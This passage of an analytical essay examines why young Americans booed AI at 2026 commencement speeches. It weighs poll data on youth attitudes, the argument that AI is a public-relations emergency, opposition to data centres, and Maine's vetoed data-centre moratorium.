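Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, explains more clearly than Goldberg how weak institutions could make people dislike AI. In *AI and Jobs*, he points to research showing that people take more entrepreneurial risks when they expect social policy to support them if they fail. A new technology is also a risk, and American workers "operate without a net." Bernstein thinks the evidence that AI is destroying jobs is still weak, so he sees the fear as mostly about what would happen to people if AI did destroy jobs.

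The missing American safety net can't fully explain Americans' gloom about AI, because people in countries with better ones feel much the same. Canada has public health insurance and a much higher rate of union membership than the United States, yet Stanford HAI reports that 68 percent of Canadians expected AI to eliminate jobs and disrupt industries, compared with 67 percent of Americans. Ipsos finds the same mixture of high nervousness and low excitement in Australia and Britain.

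Income doesn't explain it either. Poorer countries tend to be keener on AI, but Singapore and South Korea are keen despite being rich. Growth looks like a better explanation. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* notes that the most excited countries, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, tend to be those where people most expect AI to help the economy. This is a bit circular, since expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable opinion of AI.

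China is the most interesting case. It has no independent unions and no competitive elections, and it has plenty of unemployed young people, but its people are among the most excited about AI in the world. The newsletter Precariat Musings, in *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash*, builds on Goldberg's column and suggests that the Chinese trust their leaders to share the gains because living standards have risen so much since 1979, whereas workers in the English-speaking countries have watched the gains go to others since about 1980. This would cover Canada and Britain as well. But it changes Goldberg's argument quite a lot, because what reassures people would then be a record of rising incomes, with or without unions or a vote. (Surveys in China also reach mainly urban, educated people, and some respondents may be careful about what they say.)

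English-speaking countries also share news, films and viral clips, so media coverage could explain why they resemble each other. Georgetown Law argues that American discussion of AI has mostly dwelt on the downsides. This is plausible, but showing it would require comparing coverage across countries. A good deal of the gloomy coverage is of AI executives predicting mass unemployment, so the media explanation is partly the same as Goldberg's complaint about the industry's message.

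Schmidt offered a different theory in a 2025 Times essay he co-wrote, which Goldberg cites. The essay said that Americans "see AI as a nuisance in their daily lives", while AI in China had become more useful to consumers. Ipsos found some support for this in 2026, when about half of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62 percent across the countries surveyed.

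Weak institutions probably explain some of the American hostility to AI, but the comparison between countries can't show how much. Weak institutions alone also can't explain why young Americans would dislike AI more than old ones, since Americans of every age live under the same government. Goldberg has to use the job market to explain that, because new graduates are the most exposed to it.

### Khanna and the American Conservative

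Ro Khanna, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, spoke at Suffolk University in Boston on 17 May, two days after Schmidt's speech. He told the graduates that AI must serve "workers, not billionaires", and the audience applauded loudly. In *Ro Khanna blames 'clueless' boomers for Gen Z booing AI*, Angelo (2026) quotes him as saying afterwards that many of the older speakers were "clueless about how young people feel about the current broken economy".

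Khanna and Goldberg agree that the argument is about who benefits from AI, but Khanna is more hopeful about politics. In February he and Senator Bernie Sanders published a seven-point plan that would shift taxes from labour to capital and pay for trade and technical schools. He also wants the government to give jobs to young and displaced workers, somewhat as Roosevelt's New Deal did. Unlike Sanders, he opposes a moratorium on data centres. Goldberg writes that America "simply" lacks the political infrastructure to distribute the benefits, which would be an obstacle to nearly everything Khanna proposes.

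The applause at Suffolk shows that a speaker could talk about AI to graduates that week and be cheered. It fits Goldberg's reading but only weakly supports it. A line about billionaires might have got the same applause without mentioning AI, and Wozniak and Chieng were also applauded for speaking up for humans without proposing any policy. The applause for Wozniak, who was born in 1950, also doesn't fit the complaint about boomers. On the claim that the economy is broken, Angelo notes that youth unemployment was 7.6 percent in April, down from a peak of 9.2 percent the year before.

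*Generation AI Has Its Doubts*, published in The American Conservative, described much the same unease before Schmidt's speech made it national news. Responding to Caulfield's speech in Orlando, it argues that AI means productivity and new markets for executives near the end of their careers, and competition for students. This fits Goldberg's argument, but the article doesn't mention unions, super PACs or the welfare state. It concludes that the students rejected the assumption that "every technological advance automatically represents social progress."

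If Goldberg is right, a government that shared AI's gains fairly could win over many of the graduates, but it might not if the American Conservative is right that some of them don't regard what AI offers as a gain. Max Pascual's objection, that artists enjoy the work itself, is much closer to the magazine's view. The magazine is also more pessimistic than Goldberg. It doubts that the democratic process can easily settle the matter, while Goldberg thinks only political action could.

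### A demand or just a noise

The most serious objection to the column is that Goldberg infers a political position from booing. The shouts that people remembered included "AI sucks!" in Orlando and "Epstein files!" in Tucson, and neither is about the terms on which Americans adopt technology. Her main example is Schmidt, but the syndicated text never mentions the allegations against him or the groups that had planned to boo him for them. Her ending also misreads Schmidt's "find a way to say yes", which was general career advice, so the boos can't have been a "no" to a request to accept AI.

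Surveys don't show a clear political demand among young people either. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states, reported by Stanford HAI, 38 percent of people aged 18 to 29 said federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, and 35 percent said it would go too far. Among those over 65, the figures were 51 and 16 percent. If young people were refusing AI because nobody governs it, they should be the group most in favor of regulation, but they were much more divided than people over 65. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, published in the newsletter Free Systems, makes the general point that "voter anxiety is not the same as backlash". Ramamurti, who would like AI to be a big political issue, concedes that it was still a lower-tier concern for voters, though it was rising faster than any other.

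The best reply is that people can refuse something without having a policy to put in its place. Commencement speakers don't take questions, so a graduate who objects to a speech can boo, turn away or keep quiet. The boos often came when speakers presented AI as settled, calling it the next Industrial Revolution or saying that it was "rewriting production as we sit here" or would "touch every profession". Even Schmidt, who invited graduates to help shape AI, first said that it would shape the world regardless. In The Atlantic, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that many Americans are "not convinced they're going to be the winners", based on the last 20 years of technology. That is a judgement about power and money, and people can make it without any view on federal regulation.

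This reply is a good argument that many of the graduates resented hearing that the decision had already been made, which is a weaker claim than Goldberg's. Marquette is better evidence for the weaker claim than Tucson, because the students who petitioned against Duffey had asked for a say and hadn't got it, though they had asked for a say in the choice of a graduation speaker.

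## Whether young people hate AI

Pollsters ask young people how AI makes them feel, what they think it will do to society and to their own careers, and how often they use it, but rarely whether they hate it. The same person can be positive about AI in some answers and negative in others. A student nurse might enjoy chatting with ChatGPT every evening, feel sure that hospitals will still need her, and believe that AI will ruin politics. A translator might think AI is wonderful for the world but disastrous for translators. Kian Howe, the Marquette senior, called AI "a wonderful tool" but wanted universities to keep it out.

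### What young people told pollsters

The main survey of young people's feelings about AI is Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), part of a research series with the Walton Family Foundation and GSV Ventures, an investment firm. Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 online from 24 February to 4 March 2026, about two months before Caulfield spoke. Forty-nine percent agreed that AI made them feel curious, 42 percent anxious, 31 percent angry, 22 percent excited and 18 percent hopeful. Since 2025, excitement had fallen by 14 points and hope by 9, while anger had risen by 9 and anxiety had hardly changed.

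Goldberg quoted the 18 percent of respondents who felt hopeful. The other 82 percent weren't necessarily hopeless, because respondents could also neither agree nor disagree. Nearly half were curious, and people aren't usually curious about something they hate.

In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026) report in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* that 55 percent of those under 30 were more concerned, up from 47 percent a year earlier. Eleven percent were more excited, and roughly a third felt both equally.

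The figure commentators cited most on AI's effects on society came from the New York Times poll released on 18 May. According to Goldberg, 47 percent of voters under 30 rated AI "mostly bad", the highest share in any age group. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 adults about AI's impact over the next 20 years. Of those under 30, 48 percent expected a negative impact on society, but only 37 percent expected a negative impact on themselves. So at least one in ten young adults expected AI to be bad for society without expecting it to be bad for them.

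Young people are gloomier about their careers. *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025), from Harvard's Institute of Politics (IOP), surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 in early November 2025. Fifty-nine percent saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 48 percent for outsourcing and 31 percent for immigration. Among college students the figure was about 70 percent, according to Hollingsworth and Gecker. When Harvard asked whether AI would create or take away opportunities for them, a smaller share, 44 percent, expected to lose opportunities, while 14 percent expected to gain them and 40 percent expected no change or weren't sure.

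In the Harvard poll, 63 percent of college students also trusted AI for school and work tasks. If the 70 percent figure comes from the same poll, at least 33 percent of students both trust AI to do such work and see it as a threat to their prospects. These views are consistent, since AI wouldn't threaten jobs if it couldn't do the work.

Gallup also asked those with jobs about AI in the workforce. Of these, 48 percent said the risks outweighed the benefits, and 15 percent said the opposite. Goldberg wrongly applied the 48 percent to Gen Z as a whole. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A record number of 18-year-olds are set to graduate into an economy*, wrote that Gen Z workers were three times as likely as older workers to see more risk than benefit, but Gallup didn't question any older workers.

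Young people's use of AI has barely changed, though their feelings about it have become more negative. In Gallup's survey, 22 percent used AI daily and 29 percent weekly, almost the same as in 2025, and 19 percent never used it. Pew found that 66 percent of adults under 30 use chatbots.

A poll from the summer could support either a hostile or a friendly headline. Axios and Generation Lab surveyed Americans aged 18 to 34, and Axios' *Youth poll* (2026) reports that 27 percent believed they or someone they knew had lost a job to AI, while 71 percent said they were at least as comfortable with AI as a year earlier. The 71 percent would include anyone who was equally uncomfortable in both years, so the figure doesn't necessarily show acceptance.

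### The other 53 percent

In the poll that Goldberg used to support the claim that this generation hates AI, 47 percent of young voters called AI "mostly bad". That is slightly less than half, so the poll does not support the claim taken literally. But it would be just as wrong to assume that the other 53 percent like AI.

The February Pew survey suggests what the other 53 percent might think, because its negative share was almost identical. In that survey, 14 percent of young adults expected AI to be good for society, about 30 percent expected equal amounts of good and harm, and 8 percent weren't sure. If the Times respondents divided in roughly the same way, about one young voter in seven was positive, and most of the 53 percent were torn or undecided. This is only a rough guide, since Pew asked about the next two decades and the Times asked for a verdict on AI.

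The 47 percent also covers a wide range of opinion. Someone who thinks AI should never have existed would naturally answer "mostly bad", and so would someone who finds it handy for statistics homework but dislikes what it does to illustrators. A poll of voters also leaves out many young people. In Harvard IOP (2025), only 64 percent of respondents who had been old enough to vote in the 2024 election said they had been registered.

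### Are the young more hostile than the old?

Goldberg's comparison between generations is right for some questions and wrong for others. Pew asked every age group the same questions, and the order of the groups changes from one question to the next.

| Share of US adults who, in 2026, | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| were more concerned than excited about AI | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |
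| expected AI to be bad for society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| expected AI to be bad for them personally | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the US | 73% | 74% | 72% | 63% |

People over 65 are the most concerned, and only 4 percent of them are more excited than concerned, compared with 11 percent of those under 30. The young stand out when Pew asks what AI will do to society and to them, partly because older people are more willing to say they don't know. Among those over 65, 29 percent weren't sure how AI would affect them personally, compared with 12 percent of the young. Slightly more young people than old people expected AI to be good for them (20 percent against 17), so young adults were more likely to expect either a good or a bad effect on themselves.

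Polls disagree about whether young people are more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on jobs. Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation in a March survey by Quinnipiac University (2026). In mid-May, the week that Schmidt spoke, CBS News and YouGov questioned 2,064 adults and found younger people somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In late June, Pew found no real difference between people under 30 and those aged 30 to 64.

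In *attitudes about AI by age*, a blog post responding to Goldberg's column, Levine compared the Quinnipiac figures across generations. Only 4 percent of Gen Z were very excited about AI, and 55 percent thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives. But the oldest respondents were the most likely to be "not excited at all", and millennials were more likely than Gen Z to be very concerned. Levine also noticed that people with more education and income tended to be more favourable to AI, and wondered whether college students might therefore be more optimistic about it than people their age who aren't in college.

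The Harvard poll suggests he is half right. College students were more likely than young people in general to trust AI for school and work tasks (63 percent versus 52 percent), but also more likely to see it as a threat to their job prospects. The people who booed may have had a higher opinion of the technology than their generation as a whole, while worrying more about what it would do to them.

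Young Americans are gloomy about much more than AI, which complicates all of these results. *Young Americans are losing faith in the future — and Trump* (Peck and Talev, 2026) reports on the latest Harvard poll, which surveyed 2,024 people aged 18 to 29 from 30 September to 7 October 2026. Only 9 percent thought the country was heading in the right direction, the lowest share since the poll began, and 69 percent were more fearful than hopeful about America's future. Lichtenberg argues that the story "doesn't even start with AI". He cites the economists David Blanchflower and Alex Bryson, who found that despair among young workers had been rising since about 2012 to 2014, nearly a decade before ChatGPT.

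This general mood probably explains some of the hostility in the AI polls. It can't explain all of it, because young people aren't equally negative about everything. In the 2025 Harvard poll, only 18 percent trusted AI for mental health support, far fewer than trusted it for school and work tasks, so they seem to have thought about what AI is good for.

### Does using AI make people dislike it?

Goldberg hints that young people dislike AI because they are so exposed to it. Nilay Patel of the technology site The Verge goes further, writing that Gen Z "seems to hate AI more and more as they encounter it", as quoted in NextDraft's *Life is an Information Superhighway*. If contact with AI caused dislike, heavy users should dislike it more than people who avoid it.

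Within Gen Z, by contrast, people who use AI daily feel far more positive about it than people who never use it. In Gallup's survey, 44 percent of daily users were excited about AI, compared with 4 percent of non-users. Only 18 percent of daily users were angry about it, compared with 59 percent of non-users, and 28 percent were anxious, compared with 60 percent. Non-users make up about a fifth of Gen Z but, by these figures, more than a third of those who are angry about AI.

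People who can't stand AI will stop using it or never start, so the daily users are partly people who liked it to begin with. Gallup accurately calls frequency of use the strongest predictor of positive feeling toward AI, but that doesn't prove that using AI makes people like it.

Changes over time are a slightly better test. Young people weren't using AI more often in 2026 than in 2025, so more frequent use can't explain why they felt worse about it. Longer use might. Excitement among daily users fell by 18 points, more than the 14-point fall in Gen Z as a whole, which is what one would expect if the novelty had worn off or the tools had disappointed them. This is the best evidence for Patel's view. But anger among daily users didn't rise by a measurable amount, so most of the new anger probably came from people who use AI less often or not at all. (The sample included only about 350 daily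 users, so Gallup could have missed a small rise.)

The split within Gen Z also counts against the simple version of the theory. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core* notes that 14- to 21-year-olds use AI more regularly than those aged 22 and over. But Gallup's Zach Hrynowski points out in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that the oldest members of Gen Z are the angriest. He suspects the cause is AI's effect on entry-level jobs, and contrasts young people with someone in mid-career who plays around with AI and doesn't feel threatened. This is a guess, but it suggests that how "exposed" people are depends more on AI's effect on their job prospects than on how often they use it. A 24-year-old who never opens a chatbot may still be competing with applicants who do, for jobs employers think a chatbot could handle.

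Hrynowski has also suggested that young people distrust AI because of their experience with social media. In Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026), he notes that many of those surveyed came of age as the surgeon general was calling for warnings about social media. This could explain why young people are wary even of AI tools they find useful, but not why anger rises with age within Gen Z, since its younger members grew up with social media too.

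Comparisons between countries suggest the same conclusion as comparisons between users. Gallup carried out the newest study with the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital. Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026) describes online surveys of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, though Век's *Исследование* (2026) gives the sample as 15,925. Gallup's launch page, *Boston Children's Hospital*, also names the social media company Pinterest.

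Young people in the United States, Canada and Britain used AI least. Only 20 percent used it daily, compared with about 35 percent in Japan and Italy and almost 40 percent in Brazil. Nearly half of those in the three English-speaking countries had used it at most a few times in the past month. Adults in these countries are also unusually nervous about AI. If heavy use caused dislike, graduates should be angrier about AI in Brazil than in these three countries.

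An earlier survey by the same lab measured both use and opinion. Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens in the U.S., Brazil, and France Use AI Chatbots* covers nearly 2,850 adolescents:

| | Use chatbots daily | Say AI has a positive impact on young people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil | 46% | 68% |
| United States | 36% | 43% |
| France | 20% | 39% |

Teenagers were more optimistic in countries where they used chatbots more, but American teenagers used them nearly twice as much as French ones and were only slightly more positive. Three countries are far too few to separate the effect of use from other differences between places like Brazil and France. Optimism may also lead to use as easily as the reverse. The level of use is uncertain too, since the American share here is well above the 20 percent in the 16-country study, which asked a slightly older group.

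The surveys don't support the idea that young people dislike AI because they use it so much. But they don't rule out that some people come to dislike AI by using it. Settling that would take a study that followed the same people as they started using AI, or an experiment that gave it to some people and not others.

### Booing AI and cheating with it

A day after Goldberg's column appeared, Fortune published *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), whose full headline includes the claim that the hate "hasn't stopped them from using it to cheat on their exams". The article is gentler than its headline and gives most of its space to academics who defend the students.

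There is evidence for the charge. A Lumina Foundation-Gallup study found that 57 percent of American college students used AI in their coursework weekly and 20 percent daily. Jacob Shelley, who teaches health law at Western University in Canada, was convinced that many of his students had used AI in a final exam. Eight percent had perfect scores on the multiple-choice section, while many struggled with the essays or wrote about material he hadn't taught. He said that had never happened in his 20 years of teaching. Theo Baker, a Stanford senior, wrote in the New York Times that cheating had become "omnipresent" at the university. Princeton's faculty voted in May to supervise all in-person exams.

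But none of this is about the people who booed. Using AI in coursework isn't cheating if the teacher allows it, and a class can contain both students who cheat with AI and students who object to it. Emkay Manfull, the Central Florida student who had sworn off AI, is not a hypocrite. By Gallup's figures, only about 4 percent of Gen Z both use AI every day and feel angry about it. People who never use AI are the angriest, so those who booed may well have used it less than the graduates who sat quietly.

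Some students surely did both. Maitraye Das, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who has studied students' use of AI, told Rogelberg that students worry AI will stunt their critical thinking but feel they can't risk falling behind classmates who use it. She calls this cognitive dissonance, a conflict between what people believe and what they do. The students she describes kept both the belief and the behaviour. They told themselves that everyone else was using AI, so it was unfair to hold them to a different standard, and many kept their own use secret.

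Rachel Janfaza, who runs listening sessions with young people for her newsletter The Up and Up, heard much the same. In *A chorus of Gen Z graduation boos* (2026), she writes of AI that young people "love to hate it, hate to love it" and often use it because they feel they have to. A junior at the University of Arkansas told her about a job application with a timed take-home assignment to write press releases and social media posts. The student did it without help, then realized that other candidates had probably put the whole thing into ChatGPT and might get the job. "I wish AI didn't exist," the student said.

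Janfaza's sessions aren't a representative sample, and Das was summarizing her research for a reporter. But both describe a situation in which each student does better by using AI, whatever the others do, though all of them might prefer that nobody used it. A student can therefore use AI every day and still boo it sincerely. Deseret News (2026) reports a similar finding from the World Happiness Report, that most American college students in one sample wished social media platforms didn't exist and used them because others did.

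Pressure doesn't explain everything, though. In the 16-country study, 82 percent of young people had used AI to look up information, 68 percent had asked it for advice and 33 percent had used it as a companion, which nobody needs to do to keep up with classmates. Those who used AI as a companion reported more loneliness, but as Gault notes, the researchers couldn't tell whether loneliness led people to AI or the other way round. In Gallup's American survey, 56 percent of Gen Z still agreed that AI helps people get work done faster, down 10 points in a year. Many young people use AI because it is useful or they like it, including some who expect it to make society worse.

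Shelley puts much of the blame on universities. He says they encourage students to use AI, while shrinking financial aid has forced more of them into part-time jobs that leave little time for assignments. "Students are responsible, but I don't really blame them here," he told Rogelberg. His view is generous to students who cheat and a bit hard on people like the Arkansas student, who lose out by doing their own work. But a graduate who cheated with ChatGPT and then booed AI could be right about the job market, even if that makes them a hypocrite.

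## Big Technology's claim of a public relations emergency

Students who dislike AI but use it anyway are still customers, but Big Technology's *AI's Public Relations Emergency*, published in the week after Schmidt's speech, argues that AI companies can't ignore their dislike. The article sympathizes with the graduates ("who could blame them?"), but it is mainly about how their hostility could harm the industry.

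Big Technology argues that a generation that leaves college thinking of AI as its enemy could slow the whole industry down. It says people form preferences between 18 and 25 that are very hard to change later, which is why advertisers spend so much on reaching people that age. This year's graduates have spent those years hearing AI executives predict mass job losses, especially in the entry-level jobs they want, while the executives' companies prepare for trillion-dollar stock market listings. Those companies can grow only if they build more data centres, the large computing sites on which AI runs. Most Americans don't want one nearby, and Big Technology argues that politicians will find a way to exploit anything so unpopular.

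The article exaggerates at the start when it says graduates booed "any mention of AI". Most of the audiences that heard about AI did not boo. The exaggeration weakens the argument only slightly, because surveys from before the speeches had already shown that many young people were anxious or angry about AI. The argument depends more on its later steps.

### Do opinions formed in college last?

Psychologists call the first step the impressionable-years hypothesis, the claim that attitudes form in late adolescence and early adulthood and change little afterwards. The classic test is *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (1989), by Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin. They used American election studies that interviewed the same people more than once to estimate how much each age group's political attitudes shifted between interviews, after allowing for random error in the answers. People aged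 18 to 25 changed the most, and attitudes were much more stable in every older group.

In the 1930s Theodore Newcomb studied the women of Bennington College in Vermont. Many arrived from conservative families and moved left while they were there. Researchers interviewed them again about fifty years later and found that most were still on the left.

Young people might change more because more happens to them, or because they react more strongly to the same event. *Opening "Openness to Change"* tries to separate these explanations using Watergate, the scandal that brought down President Nixon. Young adults reacted more even with exposure to the scandal held constant. This gives the article's argument some support, since people of all ages have been hearing about AI at the same time.

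However, in 1998 Krosnick and Penny Visser found that people become more persuadable again late in life, so attitudes are firmest in middle age. Macmillan Learning's *Young Adults’ Social-Political Beliefs Differ From Those of Their Elders. Why?* accepts that attitudes settle after youth, but notes that most people, whatever their age, have become more accepting of same-sex marriage over the last half century.

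Most of this evidence also concerns politics. Friends, family and every election reinforce party loyalty, and the party usually still exists decades later. It is less clear that an opinion about a product lasts as long, especially when the product changes every few months. Facebook's first users were American college students, and their enthusiasm didn't protect the company from the "techlash", the hostility towards large technology companies in the late 2010s.

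If the hypothesis holds for AI, 22-year-olds are among the easiest adults to persuade, in either direction, and their opinions aren't yet fixed. Gen Z's excitement about AI fell by 14 points in a single year in Gallup's survey, which also suggests that their views haven't settled. The industry may therefore have a few years to win these graduates back, which arguably justifies the word "emergency" better than the article's own account of hardened preferences does.

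### Why people oppose data centres

The article reports the polling on data centres accurately. According to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, 71 percent of Americans oppose building an AI data centre in their area, including 48 percent who are strongly opposed, and only 7 percent strongly favour it. In the same survey, fewer people (53 percent) opposed having a nuclear power plant nearby, and opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63 percent since Gallup began asking in 2001.

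Gallup's 71 percent is on the high side, however. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports only 49 percent opposition for February and March, about when Gallup ran its poll. The difference probably comes from the answer choices. Annenberg lets people say they neither support nor oppose a data centre, and a quarter did so when it repeated the survey in the summer, whereas Gallup's figures include hardly anyone who is neutral. Perhaps a fifth of Americans oppose a local data centre only when they have to pick a side. CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* also noted in June that few people know much about the subject.

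Graduates had very little to do with the opposition to data centres. Gallup interviewed people from 2 to 18 March, seven weeks before Caulfield spoke, and found no meaningful difference in opposition by age. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned the water, energy or other resources that data centres use, and 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about traffic and other effects on local life, and a similar share worried about costs such as higher electricity bills. Someone with these objections might also oppose a large factory. Worries about AI itself came up mostly in the remaining answers.

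The Annenberg surveys are a better test of whether AI's image affects opposition to data centres, because they covered both. Between the spring and June–July 2026, opposition to local data centres rose from 49 to 61 percent, while the share of Americans expecting AI to be bad for the country went from 42 to 39 percent, which is no real change. Only 29 percent of heavy AI users expected a bad effect, compared with 54 percent of people who never used it, but the two groups opposed a local data centre at similar rates, 60 and 64 percent.

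This is a serious problem for the article's claim that AI's chances of success are "directly tied to the public's approval of the technology". A campaign that made Americans fonder of AI might not get any more data centres approved. However, opposition in the summer survey was highest among adults under 30, at 70 percent, compared with 57 percent among those over 65. Young people may have begun to connect their dislike of AI with data centres, though the margin of error for each age group is wide and other explanations are possible.

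Paying residents might win more support for data centres than messaging would. In June the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) surveyed more than 3,200 adults, about 65 percent of whom opposed a local data centre. It asked everyone who wasn't a supporter how large a one-time tax rebate would change their mind. The median answer was $10,000, though 22 percent wanted more than $1 million. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, which a very large project could perhaps afford but a smaller one couldn't. Answers to hypothetical offers are a poor guide to what people would accept, but these suggest that many opponents are weighing costs and benefits, much as they would for any other development.

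The article's claim that AI companies need public consent is better supported. The research firm Data Center Watch estimates that opponents blocked or delayed data centre projects worth $152 billion in 2025, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Foreign Donors Fuel US Data Center Opposition, Records Show*. That total is hard to interpret because a delay costs a company much less than a cancellation. In Utah, the *Shark Tank* investor Kevin O'Leary planned a data centre site about twice the size of Manhattan, but agreed to cut it to a quarter of that size after local people objected and the president of the state Senate raised concerns.

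### Maine and the politicians

The article's example of politicians responding is Maine, where the legislature passed a temporary ban on building data centres. The bill, LD 307, passed the House by 79 votes to 62 and the Senate by 21 to 13, according to The Maine Monitor. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on 24 April. Five days later, the House vote to override the veto was 72 to 65 in favour, 20 short of the 92 votes needed, according to *Roll Call No. 828V* (Maine House of Representatives, 2026).

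Big Technology writes that Mills "seemed open" to the moratorium with a few new caveats. She went further in her office's announcement, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*, calling a moratorium "appropriate" and saying she would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, a $550 million data centre at a closed paper mill in Jay. The mill had provided about 22 percent of the town's tax base, and the developers promised more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. On the same day, Mills signed a law barring data centres from the state's business tax incentives.

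Maine shows that a moratorium can come close to passing and that a town will ask for a data centre when it needs the work. All of this happened before the first boo on 8 May. Mills cited the environment and electricity rates as her reasons for favouring a pause, the same concerns Gallup's respondents had, and did not mention graduates or their jobs.

The article expects more of this because of a contrast with the techlash. In those years, it argues, companies such as Amazon, Facebook and Google still polled better than the politicians who were investigating them, whereas AI now polls "below all major political candidates". It doesn't name a poll, but NBC News (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters about AI and several politicians between 27 February and 3 March, and the results fit:

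| Registered voters' feelings | Positive | Negative | Net | Very negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JD Vance | 38% | 49% | −11 | 41% |
| Donald Trump | 41% | 53% | −12 | 47% |
| Kamala Harris | 34% | 51% | −17 | 40% |
| Gavin Newsom | 27% | 45% | −18 | 36% |
| AI | 26% | 46% | −20 | 22% |
| Democratic Party | 30% | 52% | −22 | 35% |

The claim is true of the net scores, although the gaps between AI and Newsom or Harris are too small to mean much. But voters' dislike of AI, though common, was mostly mild. More than twice as many voters felt very negative about Trump as about AI, and 27 percent were neutral about AI, compared with 6 percent for Trump. When NBC asked voters to choose the most important issue facing the country, AI wasn't among the options, and only 1 percent named an issue that wasn't listed.

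AI has few enthusiastic supporters, so a politician who attacks it will offend few people. Only 5 percent of voters felt very positive about AI, compared with 29 percent for Trump. According to NBC's report on the poll, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, a third of voters thought neither party was good at dealing with AI, and the Republican pollster Bill McInturff called the issue "up for grabs". The same report shows that AI had a net rating of −44 among voters aged 18 to 34 more than two months before the boos.

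The comparison with the techlash is less close than it appears, because polls in those years measured opinions of companies, whereas NBC asked about a technology. Americans rated some of the companies highly. A 2018 poll by Georgetown University's Baker Center found far more confidence in Amazon and Google than in Congress. Good ratings did not prevent government action, however. Federal authorities sued Google and Facebook in 2020 and Amazon in 2023.

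Congress passed little social media legislation, but the companies' popularity may not be the reason. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, recalls in Axios' *Microsoft's Brad Smith on AI-era jobs* (2026) that some companies said they wanted legislation and then "basically opposed every bill in Congress". If lobbying protected those companies, it could protect unpopular ones too, and the AI industry is already spending heavily on elections. That makes it harder to assess Big Technology's speculation about data-centre bans and an AI "kill switch" in the 2028 presidential campaign.

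### The message or the thing it describes

The article concedes that AI's image problem "would be real enough with perfect comms". This is an odd concession under a headline about public relations, and the article then ends by warning about what will happen if the messaging doesn't improve.

Big Technology's main example of bad messaging is the investor Marc Andreessen, who appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast that week. He praised AI systems because they never get sick, never get depressed after a break-up and never file "HR complaints". Andreessen was arguing that AI would raise productivity and create jobs, and a public relations adviser could have helped him say so more tactfully. But more tactful wording wouldn't change the fact that an employer might prefer software to a graduate for the reasons he listed.

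Warnings about jobs pose a harder problem. TechSpot's *Microsoft president says AI backlash at graduation events should be wake-up call* cites two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave "most" white-collar jobs 12 to 18 months. If executives believe such forecasts, softening them to protect their image would mislead the people with most at stake, and if they don't, they have been frightening students for nothing. The article addresses only the first possibility, allowing that it is better to warn of a catastrophe you expect, though this is "a tough sell when you're part of what's causing it."

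If the message were the main problem, the people who had heard the most about AI should think the worst of it. Annenberg's researchers found that how much people had used AI made a difference to their outlook, but how much they had heard about it didn't. This isn't conclusive, because the survey didn't record what people had heard. But respondents expected AI to do the most harm to privacy, children's safety online and jobs, and executives don't usually advertise AI as a threat to privacy or children.

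Medical research was the only one of 13 areas in which more people expected AI to help than to harm, which suggests that a careful speaker would talk about medicine. Schmidt drew the loudest boos of the night when he did so in Tucson, though that speech isn't a fair test of the message.

Several people nevertheless blamed the talking. On 22 May the hosts of All-In (2026) and their guest, the fund manager Gavin Baker, spent about 15 minutes on why Americans had turned against AI. Chamath Palihapitiya, a venture capitalist and former Facebook executive, blamed the way AI executives talk. (The episode's automatic transcript doesn't label the speakers, so who said what is less certain than usual, except for a remark by Baker that NPR quoted.)

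In *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs* (Schlott, 2026), New York Post columnist Rikki Schlott complains instead that commencement speakers were making Gen Z's anxiety worse and spoiling the end of college, on a subject that students "probably have a better grasp of" than the speakers do. She is right that a property developer or a record executive has no special knowledge of where AI is going, and some graduates did say they were sick of hearing about it. But the speakers can't have caused much of the anxiety, because more than half of young Americans already saw AI as a threat to their job prospects in November 2025. Audiences also didn't object every time AI came up, since they cheered Wozniak and Chieng for taking their side.

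Smith took the boos more seriously, calling them a "powerful wake-up call for the tech sector" in an essay of 10 June, partly because young people have usually been the first to embrace new technology. He argued that graduates see the benefits of AI but want to decide for themselves what role it plays, and that their answer to people who want computers to replace workers was "not so fast". He added that Microsoft had a reason to listen because it sells to people with jobs. A few days later he told Axios that the debate had been "too focused on grandiose predictions".

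One of the grandest of those predictions came from Smith's colleague Suleyman. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s president responds to the AI backlash with a 3,000-word essay* (2026) also criticizes Smith for offering no change of policy and for advice that came down to adapting. He assured graduates that they were better prepared for AI than older people, who have decades of habits to unlearn. That is kinder than Borchetta's "Deal with it", but it still leaves the adapting to them. Smith says graduates want more control over how employers use AI. An essay can't give them that, but a promise about how many junior people Microsoft would hire might have been a start.

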